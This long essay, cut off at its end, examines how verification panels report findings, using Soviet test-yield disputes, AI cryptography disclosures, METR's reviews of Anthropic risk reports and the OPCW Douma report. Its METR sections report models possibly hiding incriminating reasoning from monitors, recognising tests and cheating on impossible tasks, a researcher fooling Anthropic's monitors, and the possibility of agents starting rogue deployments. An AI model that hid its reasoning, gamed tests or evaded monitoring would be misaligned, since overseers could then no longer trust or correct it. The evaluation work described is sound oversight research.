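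A single probability also includes the panel's own starting belief. The 2.6% assumes a 20% chance of a violation before anyone looked. A more suspicious government that started at 50% would get 9.5% from the same evidence, even if it trusted the panel. The panel could help governments with either starting belief by publishing its error rates. In the example, it clears 10% of violators and 95% of innocent parties, so a finding of compliance is 9.5 times as likely when the party is innocent. Each government can apply that ratio to its own starting belief.

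### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable a claim is. Intelligence analysts use "confidence" to mean how good the evidence behind that estimate is, and so how much the estimate might change with more evidence.

Suppose two panels each put the chance that a company ran no undeclared training at 70%. One has read every log and found an unexplained discrepancy with the power records. The other has only spoken to two engineers. The first figure will probably not change much, but the second could go to 95% or to 20% once someone reads the logs. A relying party might act on the first and ask for more work on the second. Under the American directive, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers easily take "high confidence" to mean "high probability", although an analyst can have high confidence that the odds are about even.

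In 2005, the commission in Northern Ireland could have stated high confidence that the weapons it saw were gone and lower confidence that the IRA had no others. Later reports of a few stray guns would then have cast less doubt on the finding.

### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The US government got into much worse trouble over likelihood and confidence in the 1980s. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until September 1990. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The Politics of Verification* that disputes about the value of limiting tests explain the delay better than any real disagreement about verification. They were not neutral, since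 Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged with Soviet scientists to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But much of their case rests on measurements and official statements that others could check.

#### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends pressure waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording, divide it by the period of the wave, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, m. They convert this into a yield of Y kilotons with a formula of the form

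m = A + B log Y,

where the constants A and B come from explosions of known size.

A formula often used for the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, has A = 4.45 and B = 0.75. For a test of magnitude 6.1, subtracting 4.45 leaves 1.65, dividing by 0.75 gives 2.2, and 10 to the power of 2.2 is about 158 kilotons, so the test appears slightly over the limit. A formula for the American site in Nevada, with A = 3.92 and B = 0.81, gives about 490 kilotons for the same magnitude, more than three times the limit.

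The difference comes from the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explained in a 1988 study that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the Soviet site is old, cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield there. American scientists had evidence of this effect by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

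Seismologists have published several formulas for each site, so choosing the right site still leaves a choice of formula. The National Academies quote a pair that Adushkin published in 1996, and *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives another for the Soviet site.

| Formula | Test site | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Soviet | 158 kilotons |
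| 4.45 + 0.77 log Y | Soviet | 139 kilotons |
| 4.48 + 0.79 log Y | Soviet | 112 kilotons |
| 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada | 491 kilotons |
| 3.87 + 0.86 log Y | Nevada | 392 kilotons |

The comparison is a little unfair, because seismologists calculate magnitudes in slightly different ways and might not all assign 6.1 to the same explosion. Still, if a panel announced only "above the limit" or "below the limit", its answer would depend on its choice of formula as well as the data. In the 1980s readers could not check that choice, because the US government kept its own constants classified.

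#### Half a correction

Both sides began observing the 150-kiloton limit in the spring of 1976, and the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests soon reported yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately and Moscow rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

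The first pair of formulas above can illustrate the effect. A test of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08 at the Soviet site and 5.68 in Nevada, so the full correction is 0.40. If an analyst subtracts only 0.20 from the Soviet reading and then uses the Nevada formula, the answer is about 265 kilotons. A legal test would look like a serious violation. (The government's actual figures may have been different.)

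Leaning towards the higher estimate raised both the detection probability d and the false-alarm probability f. That may be a reasonable choice for a military planner, but a number that includes a safety margin looks the same as a best estimate. The panel could have reported the best estimate and the margin separately and let officials decide which to use in an accusation.

Later reviews also found no technical basis for the charge. In February 1987 Milo Nordyke, who led treaty verification work at the Livermore laboratory, told a Senate committee that the statistics were consistent with Soviet compliance. Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to be lenient toward the Soviet Union.

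#### What a factor of two means

The US government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. If a test has a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half will fall between 118 and 190. For the test measured at 158 kilotons, the corresponding 95% range is 79 to 317 kilotons.

From that reading alone, an analyst would put the chance that the true yield was above 150 kilotons at about 56%, which is just enough for "likely" on today's American scale. Anyone who looked at all the tests together would reach a quite different conclusion, because if a country often tests right at the limit, about half of those tests will read above it through random error alone. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method.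 About as many American tests did when analysts applied the same methods to them. All the estimates were within the scatter expected if both countries were complying. The treaty also had an understanding, known as the "whoops" clause, that allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, so even a true yield of 158 kilotons need not have been a violation.

Defense Department witnesses described the uncertainty to Congress in the most alarming way, saying that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. That is possible, but a 300-kiloton test has only about 1 chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or less. Two such tests would both be estimated that low about once in 1,600 times, if their errors were independent. A country planning to cheat would also have to consider that a 300-kiloton test is as likely to be estimated above 600 kilotons as below 150.

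Independence matters here because a wrong correction for geology shifts every estimate in the same direction, and averaging over more tests does not remove this error. The government could have reduced the random error by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If three independent methods each have a factor-of-two uncertainty, the combined factor is 2 to the power of 1/√3, or about 1.5. Reducing the systematic error required setting off or observing explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

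#### "Likely violation"

In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the evidence on Soviet testing was ambiguous, and in the same finding called a number of tests a "likely violation" of the treaty. Two months later the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) referred to "Soviet violations" without either qualification.

The administration used the phrase again in March 1987. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained to Congress what it meant. He said the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. The United States could not yet do so, and he gave this as the reason for calling Soviet violations "likely".

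This confuses confidence with likelihood. If the evidence is too poor to establish compliance, the proper conclusion is low confidence, and the chance of a violation could be high or low. The director also referred to the "totality of evidence", which may have included intelligence the public could not see. But the Office of Technology Assessment noted that seismic evidence was considered the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields, and that evidence did not support the word "likely".

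The wording mattered outside seismology because, as Evernden and Marsh pointed out, the chance of a wider test ban in the near future depended partly on how Americans saw the Soviet record on existing treaties. In February 1990 the Bush administration retreated to saying that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit. This left open the possibility that Washington had misread the evidence.

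#### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes the cable. The speed of the shock wave gives the yield, to within a factor of 1.3 according to the administration.

In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch CORRTEX measure an American test. The Washington Post reported that the readings were around 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported with delight that Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned.

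C. Paul Robinson, then an ambassador in the testing talks and later a critic of the 2012 review of the nuclear test ban, said the yield was "clearly below" the limit. He may well have been right, since a reading of 155 kilotons with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is compatible with anything from about 119 to 202 kilotons. But Soviet tests with estimates slightly above 150 deserved the same allowance. The experiment showed that a reading just above a threshold proves little, even with the instrument the administration preferred. It did not show that seismology was the better method, because it was only one explosion and TASS had every reason to welcome the result.

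A better test would have compared many seismic estimates with true yields. During the ratification process, Moscow gave Washington the yields of five past Soviet tests and did not object to their publication. The US government still refused to release them or the yield of the joint test in Kazakhstan. A lawsuit seeking the data ended without success after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1989, however, a Soviet journal had published the yields of many older tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of these tests, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four tests are a small sample, and the yields came from the Soviet side, but the administration claimed the same accuracy for CORRTEX.

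Given what it knew by 1988, the government could have published a statement like this without revealing any secret constants: "Our best estimate for the largest test is somewhat above 150 kilotons, but we cannot exclude a yield well below that. The tests as a group look as we would expect if the Soviet Union were observing the limit."

### How ranges leak

A panel that prefers ranges to verdicts has to keep track of every range it has given. Suppose it knows what share of a company's chips did declared work in February. In March it tells one government that the share was between 80 and 95%. In May it tells another government that it was between 90 and 99%. Anyone who has seen both ranges knows that the share was between 90 and 95%.

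A reader can combine the two ranges by taking the higher of the lower ends and the lower of the upper ends. This works because February's figure is fixed and both ranges definitely contain it. If each range had a 5% chance of missing the figure, the overlap would still contain it at least 90% of the time. But if the panel had discovered new records in April, the second range might correct the first, and combining them would mislead the reader.

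Threshold answers leak information in the same way. Someone who is allowed to ask whether the share was above 50%, then above 75%, and so on, can halve the remaining interval with each answer. Seven answers locate the share to within one percentage point.

#### Rounding and fixed bands

Rounding helps only if the panel always rounds in the same way. If the panel rounds 92% to the nearest ten points, it reports 90%, and readers learn that the figure is between 85 and 95%. If it later rounds the same figure to the nearest 25 points, it reports 100%, and readers learn that the figure is at least 87.5%. Readers who see both answers can narrow the range to between 87.5 and 95%.

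It is safer for the panel to decide, before it sees the evidence, to report only fixed bands (0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%). It then gives the same answer about February however often people ask. Choosing the bands in advance also avoids a smaller leak. If a panel picks the range 90–99% after seeing the evidence, readers can infer that its estimate is probably near the middle.

Reporting a figure in bands can still reveal its approximate value when it changes over time. If a share usually moves by only a point or two a month, and the panel's answer changes from 60–80% to 80–100%, the share must be close to 80%. The panel can reduce this risk by reporting less often.

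Ranges for related quantities can also reveal something the panel hasn't disclosed. If a panel publishes that a run used 7 to 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and later mentions that the model has 400 to 500 billion parameters, a competitor can use the rule of thumb for training compute to work out that the company trained it on roughly 23 to 33 trillion tokens, even though the panel said nothing about training data.

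Adding random error to the answers solves the problem only if the panel draws the error once and reuses it. If it draws a fresh error each time, with a typical size of 5 points, the average of 100 answers will typically be off by only half a point.

#### Limits on questions

The panel therefore needs a single register of everything it has told anyone, and a limit on how many answers it gives about each fixed quantity. Answers about related quantities should count towards the same limit. The panel should decide when to refuse based on how many answers it has already given, whatever the secret figure is. If it refuses only when an answer would embarrass the company, everybody will soon understand that a refusal means the answer is embarrassing.

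These precautions can make a finding useless to the people who need it. If an agreement requires 90% of chip time to go to declared work, a reported range of 80–100% does not show whether the company met the requirement. The parties should put one boundary exactly at the agreed threshold and have few others. A company just above the threshold then reveals only that it passed. This will frustrate governments that want early warning of trouble.

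### What a biased expert can credibly say

Coarse ranges can also be justified when leakage is no concern. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much an expert can convey to a decision-maker who knows that the expert wants something slightly different.

In the standard example, the expert sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The number could be how dangerous an AI model is. A government that cannot see the number has to choose how strictly to regulate the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The government wants strictness to equal danger, but it knows the expert wants the rules to be 0.1 stricter than that. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the government's choice and the choice that side would have preferred. The expert can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true.

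Precise reports would then soon become uninformative. If the government believed them, an expert who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The government would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the expert would exaggerate more.

An expert can still honestly report "low" or "high" if the dividing line is at 0.3. The government responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An expert who sees exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, and so is indifferent between the two words. Below 0.3 the expert prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so the expert has no reason to lie.

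A line at 0.5 would not work. The two responses would then be 0.25 and 0.75. An expert who saw 0.45 would want a response of 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and would therefore say "high" even though 0.45 is below the line.

With a bias of 0.1, the expert cannot use three ranges. Under Crawford and Sobel's condition, each range is wider than the one before by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. If there are two ranges and the first has width w, then w + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w = 0.3. Three ranges would have a total width of 3w + 1.2, which is more than the scale's width of 1. With a bias of 0.05, the expert can use three ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the expert can use only one range covering the whole scale, so the report is worthless.

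A panel that hopes the company will invite it back may instead want rules that are 0.1 too lenient, which moves the line to 0.7. In either case, a report of "0.62 to 0.64" would look more informative than "high" or "low", but a government that understood the panel's bias would have no reason to trust the extra precision.

The model fits a sealed finding fairly well, because readers cannot check what the panel says. It fits less well if someone may open the archive later, or if members would lose their reputations over a false report. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan later showed that a decision-maker can learn more from two experts with opposite biases than from one. This is an argument for letting each rival appoint some of the members.

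The model also assumes that the government knows the size of the bias. In 1977 the American review panel deliberately biased its estimates of Soviet yields upward. Readers who knew the size of that bias could have corrected for it, but the constants were classified, so people outside the government could not.

### The cryptography statements of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They published almost none of the supporting evidence. No panel took part, and the companies worked out with the US government what to disclose and when.

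Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA) had called new discoveries by AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing* reported that, in a separate statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters on 3 December that there had been a new and "valid" discovery concerning algorithms now in use.

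| Who | What they asserted | How they limited it | What they withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US agencies, 2 December | AI discoveries are a significant threat to systems that protect key information | Not "immediate and widespread" | What the discoveries are |
| British officials, 3 December | A new, valid discovery about algorithms in use | They agreed with the US limit; 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection | The specifics, and any account of how they checked |
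| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 December | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which have always existed | No immediate threat to the public; no effect on the US post-quantum standards | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

Post-quantum cryptography is a newer kind of encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

#### What readers could work out

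The successive statements narrow down the possibilities as overlapping ranges do. The weaknesses are in algorithms in current use. They are mathematical, so better programming will not fix them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, and moving to those standards is the remedy. Since the standards mainly replace older methods of exchanging keys and signing messages, the weaknesses are probably in one or more of those methods. Knowing this would not help an attacker much, because there are few older methods and they are well known, and the companies could hardly have given useful advice without revealing it.

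The statements contain much less about how serious the weaknesses are. Nobody gave a probability, a cost or a date. Nobody published a threshold for "immediate" either, and the statements qualify the word differently. The US agencies ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few targets. The companies ruled out an immediate threat "to the public", which might not include threats to government secrets.

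Deadlines are a better guide to what people believe, because meeting them costs money. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. In Crawford and Sobel's model the expert's words cost nothing, whereas this move is expensive, so the companies would be less likely to make it for a weakness they did not take seriously. In the National Cyber Security Centre's *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography*, chief executive Richard Horne kept to a target of January 2031 for the highest-priority work. Whitehouse called the existing timetable "sufficient", though he wanted organisations that could move faster to do so. A bank that read both would know that two well-informed parties had chosen dates about four years apart,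 but not whether they disagreed about the danger or whether technology companies can change their systems faster than a whole country can.

#### Silence and retelling

Rumours spread before the official statements. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them to a comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on 24 November and a post four days later claiming that a laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, a widely used encryption method. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from several people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the AI companies' silence had made the situation "a clown show".

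The official wording also lost its qualifiers when it was reported. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that technology firms had warned that internet encryption was "no longer safe", omitting "some" and "not immediate". It also quoted Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." Readers could tell from this that he was worried, but could not judge whether they should be worried too.

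#### How much the confirmations add

The companies have some reason to make their models sound impressive, so Britain's confirmation matters. The National Cyber Security Centre has expert staff and does not sell AI models. But it is part of an intelligence service that works closely with the NSA, and CNA reports no details of how anyone checked the discovery. The Chinese government might reasonably treat the American and British statements as one source. The separate findings of two rival companies are probably stronger evidence that something is wrong with the mathematics, although outsiders do not know whether both found the same weakness.

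The US government's own interests are also unclear from outside. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions. It both makes and breaks codes, so it might want such research to stop for the public's safety or for its own advantage.

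Outside experts could say much more about a different result that week. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on two post-quantum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic say the attack is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced on 5 December. Anthropic had shared a draft with outside cryptographers, as The Standard's *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* reported, and a newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed it. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the standards' lowest security levels, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. A bound like that is far more useful to readers than "not immediate", and other cryptographers can check it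 against the published papers.

A small panel of cryptographers could have offered something similar for the secret weaknesses. It could state which of a few wide bands covers the effort needed to attack keys of the usual length, with the bands fixed in advance so that they reveal little about how close an attacker might be. To test the claim directly, the panel could also generate fresh keys, shorter than those in real use if necessary, and ask each company to break them. If the companies returned the right answers, the panel would know that the attacks worked on keys of that length without having seen the methods.

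## Redactions, dissent and control of the published account

A panel's carefully worded report can still mislead readers if someone else decides which parts they see. Suppose a panel studies a company's training records and writes, "All declared runs were below 10²⁶ operations, but one hall used 8% more electricity than its logs explain." Most readers would want to know about the electricity, but a company that controlled the redactions could hide it without forging anything, by deleting the second half of the sentence.

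The company could have limited the question to declared runs, so that the panel never looked at the meter. It could persuade the panel to put the electricity in an appendix and leave the caveat out of the summary, which is all that most people read. It could delete the second half of the sentence on the grounds that electricity use is a trade secret. It could hold the report back until the model had been on sale for two months. Or it could announce a day early that independent experts had confirmed its compliance, and journalists would probably repeat that.

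In March 2019 the US special counsel, Robert Mueller, gave the attorney general, William Barr, a confidential report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Two days later Barr published a four-page letter giving what he called its principal conclusions. Mueller complained in writing that the letter "did not fully capture the context, nature, and substance" of the work. The public got a redacted version 25 days after the letter, when many people had already made up their minds.

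A company can also release a model before evaluators have finished testing it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before Britain's AI Security Institute could verify that the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that they did. The institute's earlier tests, even if sound, did not cover the configuration that customers received.

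### Deleting secrets and changing conclusions

A host will not open its files unless it has some right to delete secrets from the panel's report. That right should cover only particular facts, and the reasons for deleting them should be ones that would apply whatever the panel had concluded. For example, a company that publicised its low electricity use last year cannot credibly call the figure a trade secret now that it is embarrassing. A right to change the panel's conclusions, by contrast, would let the host publish its own judgement under the panel's name.

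The distinction is hard to draw when a fact is both secret and decisive. A person familiar with the talks between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this was a key sticking point. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic says it deletes text that would make misuse more likely, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The standard is sensible, but Anthropic applies it to itself, and it would bear the commercial loss from disclosure while others got most of the benefit.

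Some hosts can veto a whole report. This mainly affects what readers should conclude when no report appears. The favourable reports that do appear are no less accurate, unless the panel softens its reports to avoid a veto. Suppose that 20 of 100 reviews are adverse and 80 are favourable. If the host blocks half of the adverse reports and four favourable ones never appear for ordinary reasons, ten of the 14 missing reports are adverse, so a missing report has about a 71% chance of being adverse. Readers can draw that inference only if they know that a review was under way and when to expect its report.

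### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews show in unusual detail what an evaluator saw and what it could say.

#### October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, a draft review by its internal stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests and internal evidence about how far Opus 4 could work autonomously. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It then got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had conducted only one interview by publication.

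METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If training penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. An evaluator without the right to ask follow-up questions would have relied on the first answer.

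Anthropic asked METR to judge the deletions publicly. METR considered what they covered, whether the stated reasons were right, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between the two organizations. It found them small and justified. They concerned matters such as how Anthropic filtered training data and how its models differed across generations. However, METR wanted readers to have a summary of the deleted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and Anthropic added some summary of it.

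METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly over whether Opus 4 could pursue bad goals without writing anything incriminating. METR thought this was possible in theory and that Anthropic was overconfident in arguing against it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant objections, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is a good reason to show a company a draft. But readers could not see most of the removed objections, so they could not judge whether each removal was justified.

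#### March and May 2026

METR dealt with this problem in its next review by publishing two versions. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as METR first received it. A second version assesses the revised report, and an appendix lists each objection that METR removed between the two versions.

METR also marked the objections it had dropped because of something Anthropic told it privately. In one case, METR had wanted to know whether the model wrote out its reasoning when it cheated on impossible tasks, and Anthropic answered that the model generally did. Readers have to take that answer on trust, but they can see that METR's assessment depends on it.

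Anthropic had deleted five passages from its report. METR thought that publishing them would harm the company somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though part of one passage could have been published with little harm. Anthropic had labelled one deletion as being for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. The label matters because readers who can't see the deleted text have nothing else by which to judge the deletion.

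The disagreements had become more serious. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could tell when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence from tests of its goals. METR also thought Anthropic had shown too little about the limits of the model's abilities. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

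Much of Anthropic's evidence about those limits came from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of the 16 believed it could, but five had first given other answers. METR wrote in March that all five changed their answers to no after Anthropic followed up with them.

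By May it knew that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 negative answers and one missing. The later review, of a section on automated research, was again in two versions, and METR (2026) recommends the original to readers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the updated version, also points out that the lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers would have been compatible with every respondent putting the chance at 40%. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, and called the evidence in the company's report inadequate.

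Anthropic allowed this harsh verdict about itself to be published. It had a general right to veto both the March and the May reviews but did not use it. METR said the veto existed because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared.

#### November 2026

By November the argument was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public report of August, the company said that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was not clearly false, but readers could not tell from it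 that the company was so close to a factor of two.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, to help readers of its heavily redacted assessment. It noted that some deletions were hard to describe without revealing the secret information. The deletions also limited how it could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points. Two or three short paragraphs from those who thought the estimate too high or too low would have helped readers, who had little of the evidence needed to form their own view.

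Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat on the day of publication that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions. METR does seem to have had that independence, but it was much less free to explain its conclusions.

| METR's review | Deletions from Anthropic's own report | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Small and, in METR's view, justified | Check for confidential information, under an informal understanding; no changes |
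| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Five passages; METR questioned one label and thought part of one passage could be public | Redaction and a general veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026: automated research | No marked deletions, though much of the evidence was not public | Redaction and a general veto; Anthropic used neither |
| November 2026: automated research | METR thought the public version understated the acceleration | Redaction of non-public information; METR could disclose its use and whether it mattered |

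These reviews are also slow. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review came out on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies also shared information about how they used AI agents internally, how they monitored them and what had gone wrong. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring software and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered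 the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

Some of METR's evidence came from the companies' own statements, for example that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR could hardly have published a report on four companies without accepting some statements like this. But the statements deserve some caution even if everyone was honest, because Anthropic's first answer to a similar question in 2025 turned out to be wrong.

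Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public report of over 300 pages. METR wrote the private reports first. Each company then approved which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control over the rest, according to METR's announcement of the report.

Putting the private report first is a good idea because the company has the full criticism in writing before anyone negotiates over what to publish. If the public version is much milder, at least the evaluator and the company both know it. But a right to approve evidence lets a company hide more than a right to delete it, because a deletion can leave a black bar with a label and perhaps a comment from the panel, while an item the company never approved leaves no mark. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report knew the approval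 rule but could not tell from it how many items each company had held back.

When a report covers four companies, the panel can also say that one of them has a weak monitoring system without naming it. This protects the company and still warns the public, but a customer of any of the four will not know whether to worry.

METR avoids negotiating with the developer when a model's weights are free to download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with a developer. The other three, on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, had no company involvement. The companies therefore could not remove anything from those reports, but METR also had no internal records to examine.

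### The OPCW's report on Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive against the rebel-held town of Douma, dozens of people died in an apartment building. Residents and rescuers blamed poison gas. Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged the attack. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before the OPCW's fact-finding mission first entered Douma on 21 April.

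#### The published finding

The mission's 1 March 2019 final report found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine, as a weapon. Inspectors had found two yellow gas cylinders. One lay on a roof terrace over a hole in the concrete, above the rooms where most of the victims were. The other lay on a bed in another building, beneath a hole in the ceiling. Outside experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy had modelled the impacts, and the report said the damage was consistent with the cylinders having made the holes.

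The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. But only the government side had aircraft, so a finding that the cylinders were dropped from the air would point to the Syrian air force.

#### The engineering assessment

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked internal document by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had helped collect information at sites in Douma. He had compared the damage to the cylinders and the concrete and found that it did not match what he would expect from a fall. He concluded that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" and that an exploding shell or rocket could have made the hole in the roof.

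The final report rejected the possibility of an explosion because the scene lacked the fragments and marks one would leave. It did not mention that one of the OPCW's engineers disagreed.

The director-general, Fernando Arias, replied that Henderson's document pointed towards attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate. He had therefore referred it to a new OPCW team that would identify attackers. This is a weak reason for leaving it out of the published report, which also discussed how the cylinders had reached their positions. An argument that they did not fall is no more about attribution than an argument that they did. Another leak showed that a senior official had ordered staff to "remove all traces" of the document from the organisation's registry. That is a worrying way to treat a dissenting paper, although Arias's instruction that only the mission should keep a copy may explain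 the order.

#### The complaint about drafting

In November 2019 WikiLeaks published a June 2018 email in which Brendan Whelan, a member of the mission, complained about changes to a draft interim report. His original said there was too little evidence to establish that the cylinders were the source of a chemical release. The edited draft said that chlorine, or another chemical containing reactive chlorine, had likely come from the cylinders. It also described the levels of chlorinated compounds in the samples as high, although most were a few parts per billion. It left out a discussion of whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine exposure.

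Whelan asked the OPCW either to publish the original or to attach his differing observations, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for ordinary inspections. His complaint had some effect, as the OPCW dropped the claim about the cylinders from its interim report of July 2018 and said only that the samples contained various chlorinated compounds whose significance the team was still studying.

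Another leaked record described a June 2018 meeting with toxicologists, who doubted that chlorine explained what they saw. They thought people would have fled from the gas and would not have collapsed together so close to cleaner air. According to the final report, the symptoms could not be linked to a specific chemical, partly because the mission had no samples from the bodies. The report did not include the toxicologists' stronger doubts about chlorine.

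#### The inquiry and the reply

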